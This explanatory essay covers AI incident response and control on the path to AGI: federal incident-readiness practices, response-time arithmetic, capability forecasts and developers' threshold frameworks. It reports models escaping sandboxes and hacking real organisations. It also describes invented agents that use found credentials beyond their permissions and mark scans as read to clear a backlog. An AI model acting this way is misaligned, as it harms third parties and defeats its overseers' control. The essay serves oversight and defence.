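# Detecting and correcting failures on the way from narrow AI to artificial general intelligence

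## What can fail between narrow and general AI, and the steps of a response

Narrow AI is software built for one or a few tasks, such as reading medical scans or filtering spam. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Businesses and hospitals have used narrow systems for decades, and engineers know fairly well how these systems fail. Several of the largest AI companies have made AGI their stated goal, and the systems they build on the way to it can fail in ways that are harder to foresee and sometimes harder to stop. Many of the methods for detecting and correcting these failures come from cybersecurity, though some of them don't suit AI well.

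No agreed test separates narrow AI from AGI. The definition leaves open which work counts, whether the standard is an average office worker or a specialist, how often the system may fail, and how much help it may have, so two people can agree on every measurement of a model and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Abilities also grow unevenly, so a model may be better than most professionals at finding software flaws but fail at a task a new employee could do in the first week. A product that only summarises letters can run on a general model, in which case "narrow" describes what the product is permitted to do and gives a buyer little information about the model. A rule that took effect "when AGI arrives" would therefore have no clear starting date, which is one reason developers and governments tie their rules to particular abilities and events.

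In December 2026, the most capable AI systems are somewhere between narrow and general AI. They are general-purpose models, mainly from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and a single model can write software, analyse a contract and answer a medical question. People increasingly use them as agents, which are models given tools and a goal that take a series of actions with little supervision. The best agents often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They are also good at breaking into computers. Johnson's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) reports that over the summer, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations and websites, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

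Two invented examples show what generality changes. Suppose a hospital uses a narrow system that scores chest X-rays for the likelihood of a tumour. The hospital buys new scanners, the images come out slightly brighter, and the system begins to miss small tumours. Patients may die as a result. But the system can only make one kind of mistake, a wrong score, so the hospital knows where to look. It compares scores with later diagnoses, finds the drop in accuracy, and goes back to human readers until the supplier has fixed the model. Engineers call this data drift. In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that works for US intelligence agencies, analysed 169 AI incidents in 2021. It lists data drift among unintentional failures, along with user error and discrimination (In-Q-Tel, 2026).

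Now suppose the hospital gives an agent access to email, the patient records and a command line, and asks it to clear the backlog of unread scans by Friday. The agent works out that a scan leaves the backlog once a doctor has marked it as read. It finds an administrator's password in a shared folder and uses it to mark four hundred unread scans as read. The agent may have correctly examined every scan it did examine, in which case a check of its diagnostic accuracy would find nothing wrong. The hospital also could not have listed in advance everything an agent with a command line might do, as it could have with the scan reader's possible outputs.

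Some of the difference comes from the model's breadth and some from the tools. A general model with no tools can only produce bad text. Even a fairly simple system can do real damage if it has too much access, and In-Q-Tel's list of unintentional failures already includes "unauthorized decisions". The new factor is wide access combined with enough skill to find routes the operator did not know about.

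### Five failure points

A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, goes through several overlapping phases. In a training run, the developer passes large amounts of data through the model for weeks or months to adjust its weights, the numbers that make it up. During evaluation, staff or outside experts test what the model can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards hold. They often do this in a sandbox, a computing environment they try to seal off from the outside world. In deployment, the developer makes the model available to customers or the public. During internal use, the developer's own staff may have the model write code and run experiments well before any release.

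A failure point is a place in development or use where something can go wrong and someone could catch it. Most of what can go wrong falls under five of these points.

1. **An ability nobody tested for.** Developers test for the skills they have thought of. A model trained to write better code may also have become better at breaking into networks, and if no dangerous capability evaluation (a test of whether a model can do something that would make serious harm possible) covers that skill, the developer will choose safeguards for a weaker model than the one it has.
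2. **Conduct outside instructions.** An agent does something that nobody asked for and that its operator's limits rule out, as in the hospital.
3. **A safeguard that stops working.** A filter, a monitor or a sandbox was sound when its engineers built it, and then a software update, a changed network setting or a more capable model opens a gap. This can go unnoticed for a long time, because a broken alarm makes no noise.
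4. **Weights that are stolen or released.** Whoever has the weights can run a copy, strip out its safeguards and ignore any request to stop. The developer can patch or withdraw its own service, but it cannot recall the copies.
5. **An organisation that sees a warning and does not act.** An engineer reads the alert and lacks the authority to stop the run, or a manager has the authority and also a launch date, or nobody decided beforehand what such a result would oblige the company to do.

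Real cases tend to involve several of these failures at once. In the summer's escapes, the models had the skill to attack outside systems and acted beyond the bounds of their tests. Cybersecurity experts told Johnson's publication that the test environments lacked proper technical controls and outside monitoring. Fixing any one of those faults might have prevented some of the break-ins, but the remaining faults could still have caused harm.

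### The October 2026 practices and what they call "super intelligence"

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, a guide to handling failures of this kind. The agencies were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards; the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and protects sensitive government networks; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The guide contains ten voluntary practices. Johnson describes it as the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the sandboxes in which companies test models.

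The guide's full title uses the term "super intelligence", or SI. Most writers on AI use that term for a mind far beyond any human's, but here it is the US administration's term for advanced AI, including systems people use today. The change from "AI" to "SI" is recent. When Raunak and Cihon presented *AI Incident Management* (2026) at a NIST workshop on 14 May, they wrote "AI" throughout the slides that set out the problem. By November, NIST was describing the same event in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). In December, CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) applied the phrase "super intelligence (SI) agents" to hacking tools that run on large language models, the technology behind ordinary chatbots. "SI" in these documents can therefore be read as "AI", and it doesn't imply an official finding that AGI exists.

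The agencies write mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited human supervision, and add that the practices may also suit those who deploy such agents. Hale, in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (2026), singles out models that are not yet deployed and models with reduced safeguards. That emphasis makes sense, since testers often deliberately weaken a model's refusals to learn what it could do without them. In its press release, NSA (2026) urges every organisation that uses SI to adopt the practices, with particular attention to national security systems and defence contractors. Most organisations that use SI have never trained a model, and much of the guidance will not fit them.

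### Control incidents and cybersecurity incidents

The guidance is based on a new term, "control incident", which means an event in which an agent, uninstructed, takes significant actions that breach its operator's limits or oversight. The limits can be implicit, so the agent's conduct at the invented hospital would count even though nobody there had written "do not use the administrator's password". An event can also count if nobody outside the organisation is harmed. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. The agencies therefore treat actions as instructed if they result from a command hidden in a web page (known as prompt injection) or a backdoor planted in the model.

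A near-miss is an event that did not become an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If a technician had noticed on Wednesday that the agent could open the folder with the password in it, that would have been a near-miss and a chance to learn without an incident.

The NSA's press release describes control incidents more loosely, as significant actions with real-world impacts outside the user's intent. If an agent switches off its own logging inside a well-sealed test and nothing outside the test changes, that can be a control incident under the guidance but probably is not one under the press release. The guidance's definition is more useful for anyone running a response because it covers the behaviour while it is still harmless.

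Cybersecurity teams already have a long tradition of handling incidents, which they define roughly as events that endanger information or a computer system without lawful authority, or that violate security rules. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) traces NIST's guides on handling incidents from 1991 to the latest revision in 2025. The three agencies distinguish cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or its information is the target, from control incidents, in which the AI system is the source.

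Control incidents and cybersecurity incidents can overlap, as when an agent breaks into another company's server without being asked. But a security team watching for intruders could miss an agent that moves a robot arm, contacts outsiders or makes payments without permission. A criminal who tells an agent to attack a bank causes a cybersecurity incident but not a control incident, since the agent did as it was told. Stealing a model's weights is also a cybersecurity incident only. The term "control incident" thus fits the second failure point closely and the others only in part. NIST's report on its May workshop has a broader scope, covering attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions.

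When an agent opens unauthorized connections, the team cannot tell at first whether an outsider hijacked it or it acted uninstructed. The team would be unwise to delay acting until it knows, because it has to block or contain the agent in the first hour either way. The cause matters more later, when the team has to look for an intruder if the agent was hijacked, or suspect every other copy of the same model if it acted uninstructed.

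### What the ten practices ask

The agencies arrange the practices in five stages but say that organisations should consult them continuously, so the numbering is only a rough order.

| Stage | Practice | What it asks of the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Limit what agents can reach and build ways to stop them fast |
| Prepare | 2. Organisational readiness | Set criteria, rehearse, open channels for outside reports, bring in auditors |
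| Detect | 3. Monitoring | Watch for activity that the task does not explain |
| Detect | 4. Sound monitors | Check that the monitoring works, and protect it |
| Respond | 5. Evidence | Collect, keep and analyse records of what happened |
| Respond | 6. Mitigation and shutdown | Limit the harm and end the unwanted activity |
| Recover | 7. Containment | Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work |
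| Report | 8. Affected parties | Coordinate with those whom the incident touched |
| Report | 9. Government | Notify the authorities |
| Report | 10. The public | Publish information about the incident |

Practice 1 is the most concrete. An agent should have access only to the information, systems and tools that its task needs, a principle known as least privilege. Where possible, it should run on single-use infrastructure and reach the network only through a monitored gateway, ideally one that permits only a short list of addresses. Agents should communicate with each other only through designated channels, so that they cannot coordinate unobserved. The operator should also map every place where an agent could leave something for later or pass messages out, paying special attention to any route by which it could copy model weights or run an unmonitored model.

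Some of this is standard security advice applied to agents. What's new is that the agencies tell operators to expect agents to *frequently* find and exploit misconfigurations and weaknesses. Conventional security spends much of its effort on keeping intruders out, but here the operator has put an agent that is good at finding gaps inside the system, where it may try thousands of things in an afternoon. A small configuration error that would have been harmless for years is now likely to matter. For the same reason, the agencies want people and AI systems to test the controls by attacking them before anyone relies on them. They would use AI attackers only where a stray action could not harm a critical system.

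Under Practice 1, operators should also tell the agent plainly what its task covers and which rules apply. An agent may disregard these instructions, but anyone who reviews the case later can use them to establish what "outside instructions" meant. To allow a fast response, the operator should write a policy that matches defined scenarios to intended responses, have a system that enforces it automatically, and have a way to block, contain or terminate an agent. Together, these measures provide a default action, set by rule, if nobody decides in time.

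The second practice is to prepare people through drills, clear indicators, a severity score for incidents and near-misses, independent auditors, and a channel for outsiders to report that they have found an agent in their systems. Saul (2026), who manages the team at Amazon Web Services that helps customers respond to incidents, gave similar advice at the May workshop. Saul recommended that organisations catalogue the accounts and keys their software uses, map their data flows, write down how their systems fail, and draw up one decision tree for containment that includes the consequences of doing nothing. Saul thinks the teams that respond well are no faster than others, but "they did the governance work when it was boring". This is a practitioner's judgement, unsupported by figures, but it fits the failure in which a warning arrives and nobody has decided what it means.

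The agencies ask each organisation to set its own severity scores and leave incident severity scoring for future work, so two companies could have the same escape and one could report it as serious and the other as minor.

Practice may lag furthest behind the advice in detection. According to Johnson, the guidance has security teams assess the model together with its harness (the software that connects it to its tools), the host machine and the wider network. It also warns against relying only on other AI systems to monitor and restrain a model under test. Yet Chris Painter, the president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, told Congress in October that relying almost entirely on AI monitors had become normal in the industry because there is too much data for people to read. Both positions are reasonable, which makes the conflict between them hard to resolve. Experts who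 spoke to Johnson's publication favour a mixture of human oversight, technical controls and AI monitors.

Johnson adds that many of the companies' own researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. This is a guess, but its wide range suggests that the detection delay, the time between a failure and someone responsible learning of it, may not have ended yet for many escapes. Verma argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026) that the ability to detect loss of control, in which people cannot reliably direct or stop an AI system, has fallen behind what the systems can do.

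For the response, the agencies want companies to have policies on when to take a model or a test offline. They want senior executives to take part personally in decisions to pause or restart a project, after a briefing on the risks. Cutting the power may erase the memory that would have shown what the agent was doing, but waiting to save that memory gives the agent more time. A team that has already set up logging on separate machines mostly avoids this choice, which is one more reason the preparation stage matters so much.

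The last three practices concern people outside the organisation. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), another presentation at the May workshop, distinguishes incident reporting, a formal notice to a designated government body, from information sharing, a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Practice 9 is incident reporting, and practice 10 is closer to information sharing. The guidance makes both voluntary, although some laws separately require reports of certain incidents. In the opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (2026), Parnes objects that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The objection has some force, because a company whose servers an agent has entered depends on the agent's operator to notice, work out whom the agent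 has harmed and choose to call. The inbound reporting channel helps only victims who already know whose agent it was.

Responsibility is also unsettled among the firm that makes a model, the firm that deploys it and the customer who gives it a task. NIST lists this question as an area for future work, along with updating its general guide to cybersecurity incidents.

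## Estimating how much warning and time there will be

A response to an AI failure works only if it finishes before serious harm occurs. Someone has to notice the failure, someone has to decide what to do about it, and someone has to carry the decision out. Counting from the moment of the failure, the condition is:

*detection time + decision time + stopping time < time to serious harm*

Most of the practices in the federal guidance shorten some part of the time it takes to detect and correct a failure. Least privilege and sealed sandboxes instead lengthen the time before a failure causes harm, because an agent with less access has to take more steps before it can hurt anyone.

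### A worked case in hours

Suppose a payroll company lets an agent maintain its servers overnight. At 10 p.m. the agent meets a permission error, finds a key that an engineer left in an old script, and starts using it to try to reach a database of employees' bank details. A security tester the company once hired needed 20 hours to do this by the same route, so the company uses 20 hours as its estimate of the time to serious harm.

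An engineer reads the agent's logs at noon every day, which makes the detection time 14 hours. The engineer needs a manager's approval, and the manager wants to hear from the lawyers, which takes another 5 hours. Staff then need 3 hours to find every server the agent is using and cancel its keys. The total is 22 hours, which is two hours too long.

| Term | Now | Could be | New total | What the change costs |
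|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 14 h | 1 h | 9 h | Automatic alerts, and someone awake every night to read them |
| Decision | 5 h | 15 min | 17 h 15 min | One meeting, plus a lost morning after each false alarm |
| Stopping | 3 h | 30 min | 19 h 30 min | A few weeks of engineering to build a single off switch |

Any one of these changes would be enough, and the decision to suspend the agent is the easiest to speed up. The company only has to agree beforehand that an engineer who sees the agent using a key nobody gave it may suspend it at once and explain later. Better still, software can apply the same rule.

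The 20 hours came from a human tester, though. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. If this one is four times faster, it reaches the database after 5 hours, at three in the morning. The new decision rule is then far from sufficient. Even with the off switch, the company has to notice the problem within 4 hours and 15 minutes, so it has to pay for the night alerts after all. Inexpensive changes to how decisions are made are the right place to start, but no decision rule helps while detection alone takes longer than the time to harm.

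### Rules that take months

Legislatures, regulators and standards bodies face the same condition, and the systems also improve while these bodies work. If an ability doubles every *d* months and a rule takes *r* months to come into force, the ability grows by a factor of 2^(*r*/*d*) in the meantime.

The usual figure for *d* comes from METR's time horizon, the task length at which a given model succeeds half the time. METR measures task length by estimating how long human experts take on each of a large set of tasks. In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196.5 days since the record began in 2019, and at 130.8 days for models since 2023. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put it at about 3.6 months.

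| Time until the rule applies | Growth if *d* = 196.5 days | Growth if *d* = 130.8 days | Growth if *d* = 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4 times | 1.6 times | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.9 times | 2.6 times | 3.2 times |
| 1 year | 3.6 times | 6.9 times | 10 times |
| 2 years | 13 times | 48 times | 102 times |

Suppose lawmakers draft a rule for agents that can do an eight-hour job. At the latest rate, if the rule takes a year, agents will be able to do an 80-hour job by the time it takes effect. If it takes two years, they will be able to do about five months of full-time work. So a government that needs a year to impose safeguards, and wants them in force when agents reach 80-hour tasks, has to start when agents reach eight-hour tasks. It will then be regulating a danger that most people can't see yet, which is politically hard.

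The danger an AI agent poses does not rise in proportion to the length of the tasks it can complete. An agent that writes ten times as much accounting software may be no more dangerous than before, but a modest increase in task length may be enough for it to complete a particular attack.

The time horizon also leaves out a lot. METR draws its tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each task is self-contained, with a result that a program can score. METR found that agents do worse on messier work, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Its human experts start each task with no prior context, so a two-hour task is one that a contractor new to the project would finish in two hours. The published figures cover only public models, although developers often use stronger ones internally. The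 horizon also measures only what an agent can do when asked, not how often it will do something uninstructed.

The choice of a 50% success rate matters too. It overstates the agent's ability to do a job like payroll, where an employer needs it to be right nearly always. It can also understate the danger when failed attempts have no consequences for the agent. An agent that succeeds at a break-in one time in twenty has a 64% chance of getting in at least once over twenty independent attempts.

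In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Even a 10% error, though, would turn tenfold growth in one year into anything from eightfold to thirteenfold. The horizons themselves are much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that equals a little over four months of progress, so a regulator could know the growth rate fairly well and still misjudge the models' current horizons by that much. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time as well.

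### Evidence on the pace

Developers' own records can be used to check the benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The company's agents completed an estimated 23% of these tasks without help in March 2026 and 46% in October. A share can't keep doubling, so the odds of success are a better measure to follow. They rose from about 0.3 to 1 to about 0.85 to 1. If they grew by the same factor over the next seven months, the agents would complete about 71% of the tasks by May 2027. Success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the coding tasks for inference, the work of running a finished model for its users. Checking a training run is detection work, so the agents are already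 good at one of the jobs that could shorten the response time.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses the same OpenAI data, with similar data from Google, to argue that the time horizon is a poor guide to real work. At 80% reliability, the task length that benchmark scores would predict for each company's models was 33 times what OpenAI saw internally and 41 times what Google saw. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's latest rate. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implies, which would mean the gap is widening.

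Part of this gap comes from the comparison itself, because Naam's predictions are extrapolations from a general benchmark index, not direct measurements by METR. But the results of METR's own new tasks support the same conclusion. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

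The figure a planner should use depends on the failure. For conduct outside instructions, the fast benchmark trend is the safer assumption, because an act such as breaking into a server is much like a METR task, with a clear goal and immediate feedback on whether the agent has succeeded. For predicting when AI will run a research programme alone, Naam's evidence deserves a lot of weight.

Past forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public were among those who underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies expected slightly faster progress than occurred, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to eighteen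 months.

Some forecasts badly underestimated AI progress. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would first solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. By Todd's account, an AI system seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Predictions about the wider economy were more accurate. Most forecasters expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and there has been none.

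Todd also gives two reasons for the errors, and regulators could easily make the same mistakes. First, progress had sped up in 2024, and because nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, Todd assumed a rate midway between the old trend and the new one. Second, Todd treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as a small step, although on an exponential path it is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

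Specialists who work on measurement have also underestimated AI progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) writes that the forecast already looked much too low by early March, when a new model's time horizon was about 12 hours, up from about five for the version released two and a half months earlier.

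The main exception is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 that depicts an aggressive rush to superintelligence. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable developments were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. They were grading their own scenario, and the range of 70% to 90% that Todd cites comes from the same group, so it is not an independent check. Plans based on *AI 2027* would have been early, while those based on most of the alternatives would have been late. Acting early wastes money and damages credibility, but a late safeguard may be worthless, so it makes sense to plan for a faster pace than the middle forecast.

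### Will failures give warning?

Fast progress is easier to manage if small failures come before large ones. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety paper assumes that progress will be roughly continuous, with no large jumps in ability unless computing power or research effort increases to match. If so, small failures can come first, and developers can test their safeguards on each generation of models and fix what breaks before the next. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, also expects gradual onset.

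Continuity of this kind relates ability to research effort and computing power, not to time. If AI starts doing the research, progress can be smooth by DeepMind's measure and still be far too fast for a committee to keep up with. Developers also release models in steps. The rise from five to twelve hours that surprised Cotra is close to a smooth curve on a chart, but a security team that reviews its controls at each release may have faced a doubling between one review and the next. The true increase may also have been much smaller, because the statistical range for the newer model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

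Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that no event will serve as a fire alarm for AGI. In his account, a fire alarm tells people that there is a fire and that everyone else knows it too, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. He expected signs that AGI was approaching, but thought respectable people would keep disagreeing about them until very late.

In November 2026, many people thought an alarm about AI had gone off, but informed people disagreed about what it meant. On the 5th, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after unusually deep access to the company. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that abilities were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably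 caused most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Within three weeks, one group of forecasters had called for an urgent pause, and Naam had declared the most influential charts wrong.

Yudkowsky was writing about the arrival of AGI, but a team running an agent has a simpler problem. Each of the summer's escapes was a visible, specific failure that gave the companies something to fix, whether or not they treated it as a warning.

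The group that called for a pause was the AI Futures Project, the forecasters behind *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's figures that AI is already speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had given that less than a 4% chance. They now expect that some time in 2027 a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. The 4% estimate suggests that progress has surprised even people who expected it to be fast, and that the model now predicting 2027 was badly wrong in August.

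Some people expect a sudden jump at this point because, once research is automated, better models supply more labour for producing still better ones. Each doubling of ability may then take less time than the last. If the current doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 80% as long as the one before, ability would increase thirtyfold during the year needed to introduce a rule, compared with tenfold at a steady rate. The same arithmetic gives infinitely many doublings within 18 months, which no real process can achieve, so the dispute is about when some limit will slow the growth.

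*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) considers each step of the loop separately. Recent models have added research labour faster than Davidson expected. A shortage of computing power for experiments has also not prevented a twofold speed-up, which rules out the strongest claims that such a shortage would block any acceleration. A shortage could still limit progress later, which Davidson had always thought more plausible. Davidson therefore now considers early automation of research much more likely, but an explosion after it only moderately more likely and still "far from inevitable". This seems the best reading of the evidence so far, and it still leaves a serious chance that the doubling time will shrink while a legislature is considering a rule.

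### The pace of people and organisations

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but think that human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects on society. A new drug still needs clinical trials, for example, however quickly a model designs it. Their view builds on Narayanan and Kapoor's argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that the use of a technology lags far behind its invention, especially where mistakes can kill. If they are right, serious harm will often take years to arrive, and institutions can correct a great deal in the meantime. The absence of large economic effects so far supports their view.

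They don't dismiss automated AI research and want early warning of it, but they see a growing gap between AI performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

The best reply to Kapoor and colleagues is that their argument covers harms that depend on adoption, and several of the failures in question don't. The models that broke into outside companies over the summer did so from test environments, before any hospital or bank had chosen to use them. A thief who steals a model's weights can use them without anyone's approval. And when a company automates its own research, the usual delay between invention and adoption nearly disappears, which is the case that worries Lifland and colleagues. Kapoor and colleagues can answer that open-ended research will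 itself slow this feedback loop, and METR's AI-designed evaluations, which were useless, support them for now. That answer depends on models staying weak at such work, but the point about break-ins and theft does not.

Slow organisations also delay both the harm an AI agent could do and the response to it. A hospital that takes three years to adopt an agent postpones any harm the agent could do there, but the same committees, lawyers and habits of consultation can also slow an urgent decision about whether to switch it off.

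## Setting triggers and testing for them

Several AI developers have tried to speed up urgent decisions by making them in advance, through commitments of the form "if a model can do X, we will do Y first". X is a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the developer has promised to act. Y is usually a safeguard, such as tighter security around the weights or filters that block dangerous requests. The developer needs Y in place before it releases the model, or in some cases before it trains the model further, because better security does little good after the weights have been stolen.

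Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it calls voluntary, in September 2023. It was the first company to publish such a framework, and 11 others have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have built on these frameworks, so the wording of a company's framework can now matter in law.

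### One threshold from each of three companies

The latest version of Anthropic's policy, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. The table compares one of its thresholds with one from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) and one from Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version).

| | Anthropic: AI research | OpenAI: "High" in cybersecurity | Google DeepMind: weapons, uplift level 1 |
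|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | AI doubles the pace at which AI abilities improve | The model can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of serious software flaws | The model gives groups with low or moderate resources enough help with weapons of mass destruction to add severe expected harm |
| Test | Benchmarks, comparisons with staff researchers, the company's own rate of progress | Hacking challenges and simulated networks, then closer study by experts | "Early warning" tests with an alert line below the threshold |
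| Safeguard | Formerly a written case that the company had reduced the risks from models with goals of their own; now regular risk reports | Protections strong enough to minimise the risk of severe harm, before release | Security for the weights, and a reasoned safety case before general release |
| Who decides | The company's leadership | The company's leadership, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | Governance bodies inside Google |
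| Tightened | Published risk reports; a route to outside review | Research on new dangers, including models that underperform on purpose | A threshold for harmful manipulation; reviews of some large internal deployments |
| Loosened | Longer gaps between tests; most fixed conditions for release gone | Persuasion dropped as a tracked risk; requirements can relax if a rival releases a risky model | The original aim of testing every three months dropped |

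OpenAI's threshold is the easiest of these to test, because engineers can build a well-defended network and see whether the model gets in. Google DeepMind has to estimate additional harm, which depends on how many people would try to build a weapon and what else would stop them. Anthropic has to compare its progress with the progress it would have made without AI, which nobody can observe.

A framework also needs a rule for doubtful cases. In February 2026 OpenAI applied its High cybersecurity safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. This cautious approach works best when the safeguard imposes a small enough burden that the company can tolerate a false alarm.

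### How Anthropic's research threshold worked in practice

In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of its threshold. But the company admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming difficult and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It had therefore promised to write a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not that model had crossed the threshold.

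Anthropic also argued in its February risk report that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and judged that it did not adequately support that conclusion. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that by August Anthropic still held that the pace of progress had not doubled, but with less confidence.

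In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it concluded, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. But the next day, the company told the US securities regulator that it had met the threshold. According to the filing, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic based the determination on the models it expects and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

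Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. An early warning is also meant to let a company act on a forecast. But if the July models had crossed the threshold, the company took 118 days to announce it. At METR's latest growth rate, AI ability slightly more than doubles in that time.

The consequences of crossing a threshold are also less clear than they once were. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model only if the model's abilities were far enough below the threshold, or if the company had put the stronger safeguards in place and carried out a follow-up assessment. The February 2026 rewrite replaced most of these conditions with published safety goals and regular risk reports. Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to reinforce the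 parts that had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

GovAI thinks it better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow, and expects the net effect to depend on how Anthropic carries out the change and how other companies react. That is a fair defence, but the value of an if-then commitment lies in the action it requires, and Anthropic's commitment to act is now weaker. In April the company clarified that it remains free to pause development even where the policy does not require it to, but every company already has that freedom.

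Competition explains much of the loosening. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both take rivals' actions into account, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) has a section of recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix of commitments related to competitors. The companies reason that one developer's restraint protects few people if another releases an equally dangerous model the next month. That argument is reasonable for a single company, but if every developer adopts it, each can wait for the others to show restraint first.

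### How a dangerous capability evaluation works

Suppose a developer has promised to have stronger safeguards in place before any of its models can break into a mid-sized company's network unaided. Its testers begin with a threat model, a step-by-step account of how the harm would happen. An attacker has to find a way in, gain higher privileges, move from machine to machine and copy the data without setting off an alarm. The testers build tasks for each step and at least one task that covers the whole attack. They need both because a model may complete every step separately but fail to connect them, or fail at one step but find a way around it in the full attack.

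The tasks also have to be hard enough, because a developer that wants to show a model is below a threshold needs tasks that the model fails. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve, and METR could not establish the upper bound because it did not have enough hard tasks ready.

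Next, the testers try to get the model's best performance, which specialists call elicitation. A criminal would keep trying after a failed attempt, so the testers supply tools, let the model reason at length, run many attempts and, where they can, use a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy in October 2024, it found that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step and taking the best of several attempts. The company believed the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low, and it began to track such gaps.

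Short testing periods also limit elicitation. METR had 10 business days of access each to Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026) and Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026) before their release. Once a model is on sale, its users, who far outnumber the testers, have months to discover what it can do.

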